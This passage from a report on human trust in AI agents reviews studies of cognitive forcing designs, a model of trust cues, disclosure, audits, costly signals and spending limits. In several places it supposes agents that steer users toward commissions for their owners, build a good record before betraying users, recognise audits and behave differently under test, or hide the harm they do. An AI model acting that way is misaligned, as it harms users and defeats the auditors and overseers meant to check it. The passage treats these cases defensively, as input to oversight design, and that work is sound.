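Other designs make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people chose which ingredient to remove from a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to either answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

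| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Extra step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra steps made people less likely to follow bad advice, but overall accuracy barely changed. Judging by the averages, when the advice was good, people with an extra step were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw the advice at once. The extra steps seem to have led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. They could still be worthwhile if following bad advice does much more harm than missing good advice.

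People may also resist extra steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. The steps don't always work, either. In a 373-participant study cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

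Training can prepare people for automation failures. Lee and See describe a 1996 flight simulation in which participants monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before automation took over again. Afterward, they detected far more of the automation's failures than people who had used it throughout. In another study, air traffic controllers trusted decision aids more appropriately after learning how the aids' reliability varied with the situation. These studies support manual practice and teaching people a system's limits more directly than rehearsing its failures.

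### How a cue reaches a person's judgement

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, offer a model that helps explain why so much good information has little effect. Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, they argue, so people infer it from cues. A cue improves someone's judgement only if it meets four conditions:

- **Relevance:** it really does indicate how trustworthy the system is.
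- **Availability:** the person has access to it.
- **Detection:** the person notices it.
- **Utilisation:** the person interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight.

A weakness at any step can spoil the result. If a company publishes 80% of the relevant facts about a system, and users notice 80% of those and correctly interpret 80% of what they notice, only about 51% of the facts improve anyone's judgement.

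The four conditions also suggest different repairs. The codes on the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver were relevant and available, but the officers didn't notice them, so a larger display might have helped. The drone's reliability gauge was in plain view, but people seem not to have used it. Making it brighter would probably have helped less than the written prompt did. A human-like voice lacks relevance because a designer can add one to any system, but people notice it easily and may give it a lot of weight.

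In the model, trustworthiness also depends on what the person needs. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a program that correctly classifies melanomas 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If two people both require 90% accuracy, the program is trustworthy for the one with light skin but not for the one with dark skin. A single published average would mislead at least one of them.

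Many cues come from other people's assessments, such as a colleague's recommendation or a certificate. These save effort, but they reflect the assessor's standards. For example, a data security certificate may reassure a buyer who wants to know whether a shopping assistant takes commissions, even though the certificate doesn't cover that.

### Evidence about whose interests an agent serves

The remedies tested so far mostly give people information about how well an agent performs. A record of good performance is weaker evidence of the agent's aims, because an agent with bad intentions could patiently build the same record. To judge those aims, people need cues that would be different if the agent served someone else.

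**Who pays and who gives instructions.** Disclosing an agent's sources of income shows where its owner's incentives lie, but not whether a commission affected a particular recommendation. An owner can fake openness by listing the sellers that pay in cash and omitting one that pays through a related company. Even honest disclosure may change little. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people chose a sponsored book despite a warning and "Sponsored" labels.

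An operator can also publish its instructions to the agent. An instruction to favour certain products would be strong evidence against the agent's benevolence. The absence of such an instruction would be weaker evidence of benevolence, because training could have taught the agent the same preference, or the operator might publish one set of instructions and use another.

A published rule that commissions never affect the order of products is more useful than a promise to "act in your best interests", because outsiders can discover a breach of the rule. Anyone can make such a promise, and it is hard to test. But on its own, the rule shows only what the agent's owner has promised. The owner could keep to the wording and still profit from steering users, for example by leaving low-commission products off the list.

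**Independent audits.** An auditor could test the rule about commissions by sending the assistant 200 requests, each with two equally suitable products, and choosing at random which one pays the commission. If commissions have no effect, the product that pays one should come first about 100 times. A result of 130 or more would be very unlikely by chance.

A clean result is weaker evidence, especially about rare betrayals. An agent that acts against users once in 10,000 interactions has a 97% chance of passing all 300 tests in an audit. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching it at least once, assuming the agent behaves the same way under test. Schlicker and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of deliberately deceptive evidence. The cars' software recognised official tests and reduced emissions during them. An agent that could recognise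 an audit might do something similar, so auditors should also examine records of ordinary use. An audit can also mislead if the owner chooses the auditor or decides what to test.

**Costly signals.** A signal is good evidence of goodwill if the owner of a well-meaning agent can afford it and the owner of an ill-meaning agent cannot. Suppose an owner earns $5 per sale from an honest shopping assistant and $8 from one that steers buyers towards high commissions. The owner promises $50 to any buyer who finds a cheaper suitable product that the assistant left out. An honest assistant leaves one out by mistake in 1% of sales, while a steering assistant leaves one out in 40%.

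If buyers discover half of these omissions, the promise costs the honest owner 25 cents per sale and the steering owner $10, which is more than the steering owner earns. If buyers discover only one in ten, the steering owner pays $2 and keeps $6, which is more than they would earn by being honest. The promise is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless buyers can find the omissions. An owner could also exclude most claims in the small print or lack the money to pay them. The promise also wouldn't deter an owner who planned to disappear after one large gain.

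These kinds of evidence are stronger together. A specific rule gives the auditor something to test, and an audit makes it more likely that a dishonest owner will have to pay out on a guarantee. Each must still meet the four conditions Schlicker and colleagues describe. An accurate audit report that no user reads protects users only if someone else acts on it, such as a regulator or a shop that refuses to sell the product.

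### Correcting judgement or limiting what depends on it

Limiting the harm from a mistake can protect people whose judgement doesn't improve. Suppose 20% of people who encounter a dishonest shopping agent trust it with full access to their money, and each of them loses $5,000. The average loss across everyone who encounters the agent is $1,000. A warning that halves the number who trust it would reduce this average to $500. A spending limit of $200 would reduce it to $40, even if just as many people trusted the agent as before.

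Limits also weaken an agent's incentive to build trust and betray it later, because the agent can no longer gain much by betraying it. Other limits include letting people undo an agent's actions for a few days afterward, or requiring approval for payments to new recipients. People can use all of these limits without knowing whether the agent is incompetent or ill-meaning.

Spending limits also have drawbacks. A reliable agent with a $200 limit can't buy a laptop unless its user approves the purchase. Frequent requests for approval take time, and a user who trusts the agent may approve them all without looking. An agent could also stay under the limit by taking small amounts many times. Whoever sets the limit still has to judge how much to trust the agent, but can do so once, calmly, and with more information than the user has in the middle of a task.

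Limiting human decisions can also reduce undertrust. Lee and See suggest giving automation final authority over some decisions that leave people no time to respond. This prevents an operator's unjustified distrust from delaying the response, but it also keeps the operator from correcting the automation when it is wrong.

An algorithm could instead decide whose opinion to follow in each case. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, describe one that learns from the outcomes of past decisions whether to trust the person or the AI. On data from three earlier studies, it earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original decisions. They did not test it with live users, who would also have to decide whether to trust the new algorithm. The algorithm also needs data on which decisions turned out well, which may be impossible to get if an agent hides the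 harm it does.

Spending limits and approvals work best when an agent acts on someone's behalf. They help less when a person wants advice about a medical treatment or a quarrel, because the person takes the action. A second opinion can help in such cases if its source has different incentives and weaknesses. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had such a source in Loran-C, which did not depend on the GPS signal. Two AI assistants that learned from the same data, or earn commissions from the same sellers, may agree and both be wrong.
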